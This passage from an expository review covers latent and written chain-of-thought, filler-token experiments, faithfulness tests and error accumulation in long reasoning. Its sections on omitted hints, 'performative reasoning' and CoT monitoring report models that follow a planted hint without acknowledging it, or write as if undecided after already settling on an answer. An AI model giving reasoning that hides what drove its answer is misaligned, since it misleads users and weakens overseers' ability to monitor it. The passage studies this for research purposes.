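Counters that restart at a prime number were the hardest to internalise. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that some counters are easier because a model can split them into smaller counters and run those side by side. A counter that restarts at 30, for example, can be split into counters that restart at 2, 3 and 5, but one that restarts at 31 can't be split. Liang and Pan's latent model also did worst with prime moduli, but they explained it differently.

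### Using written steps to train hidden ones

Gradual deletion doesn't specify what the hidden states should contain. Other methods use the written chain to train those states directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, give a theoretical reason for doing so. If a model skips steps that can't be simplified away, it must learn interactions among many earlier values at once, and the learning signal falls exponentially with the number of values. They instead train latent tokens to match the intermediate states of the reasoning. In their experiments, the method ran 54.4 times as fast as written chains with comparable accuracy. *SIM-CoT* (2025) also takes a training signal from every step, unlike Coconut.

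*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an early version of the idea, trained one network to predict the hidden states of a teacher model that had learned to write out its steps. With GPT-2 Small, this method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit.

Cheng and Van Durme (2024), in *Compressed Chain of Thought*, replace the written steps with a smaller number of hidden states. They run LLaMA 2 7B on a question together with its full written solution, save the hidden states, and keep a small share of them, such as one in ten. They then train a copy of the model to produce the kept states from the question alone. This copy generates the states one at a time, taking as input for each the vector from a layer about halfway up the model at the previous position. They train a second copy to answer from the question and the generated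 states.

On GSM8K, keeping one state in ten gave 17.9% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for written solutions and 8.9% for direct answers. Each answer took 0.78 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds for written solutions. Keeping one state in twenty gave 15.1% accuracy and took 0.49 seconds. Keeping more than about one in five did not improve accuracy further. Cheng and Van Durme suspect this is because each generated vector is slightly wrong and the error carries over to the next.

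A model given the true selected states instead of generated ones did as well as it did with the full chain. This suggests that a few vectors can hold the information needed for the answer, and that the hard part is learning to produce them. The test is somewhat lenient, though, because the true states were computed while the model read the written solution, so the later states may already contain the answer.

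Thinking States, a method from Amos and colleagues, has the model reason while it reads the question. The method splits the question into chunks of a few tokens. After each chunk, a small one-layer network reads the hidden states near the top of the model and, if there is something to work out, writes a short note such as "10 × 12 = 120". Another small network compresses the note into vectors and adds them near the bottom of the next chunk's columns. The notes are ordinary text, but the main model receives them only as vectors.

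This method supplies the missing path from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at a later one. It also avoids the slow training of Coconut-style recurrence, which took about ten times as long at ten steps. A stronger model or a fixed rule marks the earliest point in the question at which each written step could be worked out. All the correct notes are then available before training, so the model can process every chunk at once.

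The table compares both methods with written chains. The first row uses LLaMA 2 7B and the others use Qwen2.5-1.5B, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method and task | Direct answers | Hidden steps | Written chain | Time saved over writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed chain, one state in ten, GSM8K | 8.9% | 17.9% | 31.5% | 90% |
| Thinking States, school-level maths | 34.1% | 42.2% | 60.5% | 62% |
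| Thinking States, two-fact questions, facts taught in training | 33.5% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 16% |
| Thinking States, two-fact questions, facts already known | 31.9% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 19% |

On word problems, both methods save a lot of time but lose more than half of the benefit of writing out the steps. Thinking States keeps all of that benefit on two-fact questions, but the written chain there is short, so skipping it saves little time. Thinking States also did better than Coconut, which scored 32.7% on the maths problems, slightly below answering directly.

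Because the notes are readable, Amos and colleagues could see why Thinking States fell short on maths. Word problems usually put the question at the end, so the model has to decide what to calculate before reading the question. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The model correctly worked out that 30 units were empty, but the question was how many were empty on each floor, which is 2. Repeating the question at the start of the problems the model had got wrong raised its overall score from 42.2% to 48.7% without further training.

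## Whether the content of the tokens matters or only the extra computation

Repeating the question raised the score of Thinking States, probably because the model could then read the question before the facts. But each extra token also gives a model another column to compute in, and a written chain of thought adds hundreds. Some of the benefit of writing out steps might come from this additional computation rather than from the results the steps store.

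One way to test whether the content of the tokens matters is to replace the reasoning steps with meaningless filler tokens, such as dots. Another is to cut the steps short or alter them and see whether the answer changes.

Filler can supply only some of the computation that written steps supply because, as in the pointer example, dots add columns but no serial depth. If a model does worse with filler than with a written chain, the reason may be that it lacks the stored results, or that it lacks the longer series of steps they make possible. Experiments with fixed filler can't distinguish between these two explanations.

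### Replacing the steps with dots

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model with dots on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The strings of dots ran up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of reasoning the model had written for the same question. Accuracy didn't rise on any set, and it fell slightly on some. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, cite similar results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

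Transformers may be unable to use filler, or these models may never have learned to. To find out which, Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on 3SUM, a problem that suits parallel computation. The model receives a list of items made of digits and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, where 10 counts as 0. For the items 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both places.

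This problem has many parts but needs few sequential steps. In one layer, a column can add a pair of items, and in the next layer it can look for a third item that cancels the sum. If each dot handles a different pair, the final column only has to check whether any pair has a match.

With 12 items of three digits each, a four-layer model answered every test question correctly when it had filler dots before the answer. Without the dots it scored 66%, which is near chance for this task, despite training five times as long. In a second task, the model had to count pairs that cancel, and the key for unscrambling the digits came at the end of the input. It scored 79% when answering immediately, 94% with filler dots and 95% with written steps.

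To check that the model was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze all but its last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots available. The model had trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots. It still got 98% right with 60% of the dots, or about 110. Fourteen items form 91 pairs, so this is roughly what we would expect if each dot handled one pair.

The model learned to do this only when half of its training examples were written chains that listed the sum of every pair, arranged so that the model could compute the sums in parallel over the dots. When it trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%. Pfau and colleagues also tried more natural chains, in which later steps depended on earlier results. In eight of nine runs the model learned nothing it could apply to the dots, and in the ninth it hardly used them. Ordinary text seldom lists independent calculations,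 so Pfau and colleagues thought existing language models were unlikely to benefit from filler.

### Filler in larger models

Some larger models benefited from extra tokens without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. When the prompt also included the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem, it got 51% right, and stating the problem five times worked equally well. Rows of dots and meaningless *lorem ipsum* text had much the same effect as the numbers.

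The prompt described the filler as giving the model "extra space to process the problem", so a reader asked whether this wording alone had improved accuracy. Greenblatt kept the sentence but removed the filler, and accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as without the sentence or the filler. With the filler, accuracy stayed at about 51% whether the prompt described the numbers as filler, described them as distractors or didn't mention them.

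Other models responded very differently. The table gives accuracy in percent on the competition problems and on generated arithmetic with five to seven operations.

| Model | Competition, nothing added | Filler | Repeated problem | Arithmetic, nothing added | Filler | Repeated problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47 | 53 | 54 | 53 | 32 | 68 |
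| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 29 | 31 | 25 | 26 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 33 | 36 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

GPT-5.1 gained nothing from filler or repetition, and the older GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from filler. Repetition was generally more reliable, especially for weaker models. One reason may be that a model can't attend to later words when it first reads the problem, but every word in a second copy can draw on the whole of the first. Repetition therefore doesn't test extra computation alone, even though the second copy adds no facts.

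Filler had mixed effects on Gemini 3 Pro. It lowered the model's arithmetic score by 21 points, but raised its score on the competition problems and nearly doubled its accuracy on three-step chains of remembered facts. Filler can evidently disrupt a model as well as give it room to compute. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports an extreme example of disruption in Qwen3.5-397B, which normally got 91% of four-digit multiplications right without written steps. After a list of animals or fruits, its accuracy fell to almost zero, and it often abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs.

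Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with ten worked examples and a count to 100 as filler before each answer. Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick gained 7 and 6 points on multiplication but showed no reliable gain on arithmetic, and GLM-5 gained on neither. They also tried to increase the benefit of filler in Qwen3-235B through reinforcement learning. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, but filler gave it no lasting advantage over answering directly.

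Even where filler helps, it helps much less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could reason in up to 12,000 tokens. Written reasoning added about 45 points, while filler added about 6. Greenblatt estimates that repetition lets a model solve problems that take humans about 1.3 times as long, once the model is capable enough to use it. The results don't rule out that the benefit is limited to the arithmetic in the problems.

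### What the model computes on the filler

A higher score alone doesn't show that the model works on the problem in the filler columns. To check, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, in *Reading Between the Dots*. One of their tasks asks questions such as: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? To get the answer, 164, the model has to compute 102, 81 and 243 first. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 had gained almost nothing from filler in Greenblatt's tests, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

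The filler had to come after the question to help. This makes sense if the model uses the extra columns to work on the problem, since a column before the question can't attend to it. DeepSeek's attention patterns also fit this explanation. With filler, the column that produced the answer attended much less to the question and more to the filler, whose columns attended to the question.

In another task, the model must recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. Brauer and colleagues applied the model's final matrix to the hidden vectors at each filler token to see which numbers they encoded. They found the first number mainly at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled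 the numbers but failed to add them.

They then tested whether the answer depended on these vectors. For questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", they copied the keys and values stored at the filler tokens from one question into another that added 93 to a different remembered number. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

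A more precise version of the experiment, with two remembered numbers, transplanted only the 12 columns where the first number could most often be read. This produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler, while transplanting the other 41 columns had little effect. What the model has stored in the columns therefore affects its answer, not just their presence. But most transplants left the original answer in place or spoiled it, so the filler was only one of the sources the model drew on.

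On the equations, DeepSeek's intermediate values appeared in successive layers across the filler dots, in the same order as when it had no dots and did the whole calculation in one column. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the token that recorded it. Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on averages for one task, but it fits the theory. The dots seem to give the model more places to do the calculation it would otherwise attempt in a single pass.

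Filler tokens can help even when the model can't use them to work on the problem. In one test with no worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues prevented Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, and the filler still improved the model's multiplication. The benefit must have had another cause, perhaps a change in how the model distributed its attention.

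Which filler works best also depends on the rest of the prompt. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered Qwen's accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples and raised it when there were ten. This shouldn't happen if only the number of extra columns mattered. So an improvement from filler is evidence of hidden computation only when combined with a further test like the one Brauer and colleagues ran. A model that gains nothing from one filler might also still gain from another.

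### Cutting a chain short or altering it

The filler results suggest that most of the benefit of a written chain depends on its content. But they don't show whether a model uses a particular chain, since it may write out ten steps for a question it could have answered immediately. Lanham and colleagues developed two tests of this in 2023, using the same 175-billion-parameter model and the same eight sets of questions.

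In one experiment, researchers cut the chain of reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably didn't determine it. In a second experiment, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of people in an imaginary country own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the answer choices, and chose 4.67%. It used the altered figure even though the question still said 24%.

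For each test, Lanham and colleagues measured how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where they cut or altered the chain. The table shows this measure, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and the model's accuracy.

| Questions | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Answer changes after a cut | Answer changes after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
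| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model nearly always had its answer to school science questions before it wrote anything, but on algebra, removing the whole chain of reasoning changed more than 60% of answers. On logic questions, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, which shows that a model can also depend on text that barely improves its accuracy.

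Paraphrasing the start of the chain left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. However, this model's chains averaged four sentences, while those of current reasoning models can run to thousands of words. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing did lower the accuracy of such models.

A changed answer in these tests is better evidence than an unchanged one, because it shows that the answer depended on the text. When the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have used the text in the original run and worked out the missing part another way when the text was gone. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained on multiplication did something similar when it bypassed some of the altered carries.

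### When the answer comes before the reasoning ends

Researchers can study the same question in current reasoning models without changing the text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called probes to predict a model's final answer from its hidden activations partway through the chain. A probe that read only one token did no better than chance, so they used probes that draw on all the tokens so far and learn which to weight most.

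Boppana and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with two others. One came from interrupting the model and making it answer at once, as Lanham and colleagues had done. The other came from a second language model, which read the chain up to that point and reported which answer, if any, the text gave. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the first model is writing as though the answer were still undecided when its activations already indicate one. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

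The experiments tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, where many questions mostly require recall, and on the much harder graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, while the reader could identify the answer only later. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the final answer had been more than 90% since the end of the question.

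On GPQA, all three methods began near chance and improved together as the chain went on. For R1, the probe's accuracy rose at almost the same rate as the reader's, with an average difference in slope of 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.227 on GPQA and 0.435 on MMLU, so a good part of its reasoning may have come after it had an answer even on hard questions. Liu and colleagues similarly found that models could answer school-level problems early but could rarely do so for AIME problems.

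An early prediction doesn't prove that the rest of the chain was useless. The model may begin with a good guess and then check it, and on easy questions the check will nearly always confirm the guess. On one MMLU question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the text turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Stopping the chain at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer.

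Expressions of doubt seem to carry some information. In chains where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%, R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2% of steps, compared with 4.5% in other chains. But Boppana and colleagues found that such steps didn't consistently come before or after changes in the probe's output, so these data don't show which usually causes the other.

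One practical test is to measure how much of the chain a model can skip. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. The savings depend on the threshold. For R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA saved 50%, both with 97% of the full chain's accuracy. The chains for the harder GPQA questions therefore also contained plenty of text that the model didn't need, though it needed much more of the chain to settle on an answer than it did on MMLU.

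### Influences the chain leaves out

A chain of thought can affect the answer without accurately reflecting why the model gave it. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and got rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. Some of this variation comes from the scoring, since Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on which text is examined, as a keyword search found acknowledgements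 in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

Following such a hint takes almost no computation, so the model doesn't need to write anything down. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested whether models also leave out hints that take some work to use. The study used 11 models from six families to repeat an earlier experiment on Google's Gemini models. A simple hint states a wrong answer directly. A complex hint gives it as a calculation. For example, one hint numbers the alphabet from A = 0 and states that the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is C.

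Dhoot used only questions that each model could usually answer correctly. He measured how often the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer when given no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was at most 5 points. When models followed a complex hint, they generally wrote out the calculation.

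A further test complicates the claim that models write what they can't compute silently, which this result seems to support directly. Dhoot measured how well each model could decode various complex hints with and without writing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could find the remainder when the product of two long numbers is divided by 4 without written steps, which most of the others could not. This task is easier than it looks, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. If models wrote out hints only because they needed to, these models should have left the hint out much more often when they could decode it silently, but they didn't. Across all combinations of models and hints, models failed to mention the hint in at most 30% of the cases in which they followed it, and how often this happened had little to do with whether they needed to write.

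So current models often write out steps they could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to reason in writing from the necessity of doing so. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't decode it or because it didn't try.

### How a misleading explanation can still carry the answer

Suppose a model would normally answer A, but the prompt mentions that a professor prefers C. The model writes an argument for C without mentioning the professor, then answers C. The argument is misleading as an explanation because the professor's opinion led to it, but it may still produce the answer. If deleting the argument makes the model go back to A, the professor's opinion must have affected the answer through the text. In Levy and colleagues' terms, the argument then serves as state even though it fails as an explanation.

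Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, looked for such cases in three models with three to eight billion parameters. The usual test labelled at least 80% of the chains unfaithful because they left out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each of those chains with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%. Where the answer changed, the chain had affected it even though it didn't mention the hint. In most of the other cases the dots made no difference, as one would expect when the hint is still in the prompt and the model can copy it.

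Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that bypasses it. Some of the hint's effect passed through chains that never mentioned the hint. They conclude that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a large network.

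Their other evidence for this is weaker. When they sampled 16 chains per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's opinion approached 90% for one model. But a model that mentioned it in only 13% of its chains would reach 89% by chance. The result shows that the model could have mentioned the hint, but this doesn't make the chains that omitted it more accurate. For hints in the formatting or metadata, sampling more chains hardly raised the chance of a mention.

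A model's answer depends on its written steps mainly when the model has no other source for the intermediate results. As it produces the answer, the model can attend to results it computed while reading the question as well as those in the written steps. On an easy question, the results from reading are enough, so deleting or altering the steps has little effect. On a hard question they are not, and altering the steps changes the answer.

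Lanham and colleagues tested this by asking models of several sizes to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, with and without a chain of thought. The chain changed more answers when there were more numbers to add, and fewer when the model was larger. On seven of the eight sets of questions, it also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a related pattern, that chains of thought are more faithful in languages with fewer available resources.

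Difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the problem. Zhu and colleagues' small model had to write down the carries to multiply two four-digit numbers. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, the much larger Kimi K2.5 got 92% of such products right without writing any steps. If Kimi wrote out the same carries, it could probably have worked out most of them without writing them down.

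## How each kind of state fails on long problems

When a model depends on its written steps, a mistake in one of them can spoil everything after it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a model gets through 1,000 steps 37% of the time. At 99.99%, it gets through them about 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

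H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error if each step is 99% accurate, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improving accuracy by less than one percentage point per step can therefore let it complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. Real models break both assumptions, so they sometimes do better than the formula predicts and sometimes worse.

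### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and immediately reply with the new total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would do so 86% of the time.

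To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but they did worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible way to continue a list of wrong sums.

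Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each reply didn't have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened their tendency to match the preceding text, or they may have ignored that text, since their reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped the models that replied directly.

Some kinds of error in their context still affect reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of these models incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. The table shows accuracy on 21 of the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

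| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61% | 49% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 59% | 21% | 25% |

The open models still did much worse on most tasks when the prompt said that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, attempts made after seeing the wrong draft resembled it more than attempts made without it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, did better when they started afresh than when they saw their own failed program. The difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

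### One wrong digit

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) looked at a subtler case, in which the reasoning is right and only the result is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 to get 159,973,388,714,262. They changed the last 8 in "388" to a 9 and gave the chain back to R1 with the same question, labeled as its previous thinking. R1 redid the multiplication, and its final addition should have given the correct product, but it wrote down the altered one.

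On word problems with one altered digit, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong result whenever they gave an answer. OpenAI's o1 adopted it about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. Telling R1 that its earlier thinking was wrong helped only a little. R1 fully resisted the wrong result only when the researchers made its reply begin with a statement that the earlier result was incorrect.

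R1 also spent much less time on the problems. It took 14 to 18 seconds on three of them, compared with 74 to 150 originally, so it probably checked the supplied result instead of deriving it again. Models caught larger alterations more often.

This is weak evidence about how often reasoning models fail to correct themselves. It comes from only six word problems and a small set of long sums, and the altered chain was in the prompt rather than in reasoning the model was still writing. The models that von Recum and colleagues interrupted midway through their reasoning usually did recover from false statements.

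### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long written reasoning concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves to transfer the stack. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, to list all the moves. The models handled small stacks but began to fail at around eight disks (255 moves), and their accuracy then fell to almost zero. Near that point they also started writing less, although most were far below their token limits. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were fundamentally limited in exact computation.

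Much of this collapse could come from accumulated errors, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to tokens, but denies that it proves a basic limit, since models can recognise their limitations and adapt. It also points out that another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises the same problem. This objection invalidates the results for the impossible crossings, but doesn't affect those for the Tower of Hanoi.

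A constant error rate per move doesn't explain everything either. Claude's first mistake came before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. If every move carried the same risk, the first mistake would typically come at about the same point in both.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a better account. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 an explicit algorithm and asked for only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, even though the models had no solution to find. It didn't follow pⁿ. Their explanation is that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, that these small errors are correlated and build up over the context, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in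 which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp( −1 / (r c²) )

Suppose a model solves half of all 100-step problems. This formula predicts 94% accuracy at 50 steps and 16% at 200, whereas a constant error rate predicts 71% and 25%. Under the formula, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, more like a collapse.

The formula fitted most of the results across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model switched methods as the numbers got longer, but fitted again when the prompt prescribed a method. The results show that a sudden collapse needn't mean that reasoning has broken down, but they don't prove the mechanism, because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each curve.

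This matters for a newer study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and again found abrupt drops. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues had proposed that a model that really follows an algorithm should decline gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. For the Tower of Hanoi, at least, that test can't distinguish following an algorithm from pattern matching.

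### A million steps, and newer models

If errors build up over a long context, one remedy is to keep the context short. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake. Each call to a model handled one step. The system sampled answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes, and it discarded any response that showed signs of being unreliable.

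The voting is powerful because mistakes have to coincide. Suppose each sample is right 99% of the time, samples are independent, and all wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then

1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

With k = 3, the chance of an error at each step is about one in a million, so a million-step run would succeed only about a third of the time, compared with 99% of the time with k = 4. The run shows that text can carry an exact state through a million steps if something checks each update, but not that a single chain of thought could go on that long.

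Deleting the history also deletes anything the model still needs. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had GPT-OSS 120B compute MD5, a function that turns a message into a scrambled code, through 196 dependent calls to software tools. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each round to the next. It produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that reached an answer (62%), compared with the 14% that pⁿ would give at 99% accuracy per step. Another 71 runs never reached an answer, though some were aborted development runs. Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Moving the same text from the reasoning channel into the ordinary reply didn't restore it, so the text's location mattered as well as its content.

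The mistakes weren't all random slips. In seven of the longer runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47.

Models from 2026 can handle longer problems than earlier models, but they still have limits. Most current tests use agents, which act on a computer as well as writing, so they measure more than the reliability of written state. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached in a set of command-line tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, those rates compounded to 47% and 16%. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score with few stages, but its score fell much less when it used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI.

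Models don't always get worse as they work longer. On hard web tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 44.5% to 76.5% when its limit increased from 100 to 200 steps. The extra steps would have helped much less if the model's own mistakes had been steadily degrading its work.

### What else writing costs

A written token also commits the model to one option. If two next steps have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the token records only which one the model picked. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) treats this commitment as a basic weakness of writing from left to right and proposes models that revise their whole output as a draft.

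It is unclear how much premature commitment hurts written reasoning in practice, since a reasoning model can write "wait" and try the other option. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) cites Coconut's lead over written chains on ProsQA as evidence of the problem, but the training schedule alone accounts for nearly all of that lead.

Writing out reasoning takes time because the model generates tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds. It also takes memory. At the 136 kilobytes per token counted earlier for Gemma 3-4B, the same chain needs about 1.4 gigabytes of cache, and the model has to attend to everything before each new token. A model can also get stuck during a long chain. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) shows a 32-billion-parameter model repeating the same sentence about a variant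 of the Tower of Hanoi.

Some content is also awkward to write. A model can describe a rotated shape as a list of coordinates, but that may take many tokens and lose detail. Supporters of continuous thought make this argument about spatial reasoning, but so far it rests more on intuition than on measurements.

### How hidden results degrade

Models that keep intermediate results in their activations avoid these problems, but they fail on much shorter tasks. When Sinha and colleagues named several words in one turn and asked for the sum of the numbers assigned to them, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy without writing out their reasoning. R1 managed more than 100 by reasoning in text, and GPT-5 managed 2,176, which corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps if the error rate is constant.

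A transformer can in principle add numbers in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, so these models' failure to add seven numbers reflects what they had learned more than their fixed number of layers. The number of layers does limit tasks in which each step needs the one before, as does the problem of results that appear in too high a layer to be useful.

A second problem is interference between values stored in the same vector. Suppose a vector of d numbers stores m values, each as a direction of length 1, and a later layer reads a value by multiplying the vector by the matching direction. A stored value should give 1 and an absent one 0. If all the directions are at right angles, the reading is exact, but there is room for only d of them. Random directions overlap slightly, by about 1/√d, and together the overlaps add noise of roughly

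√(m / d)

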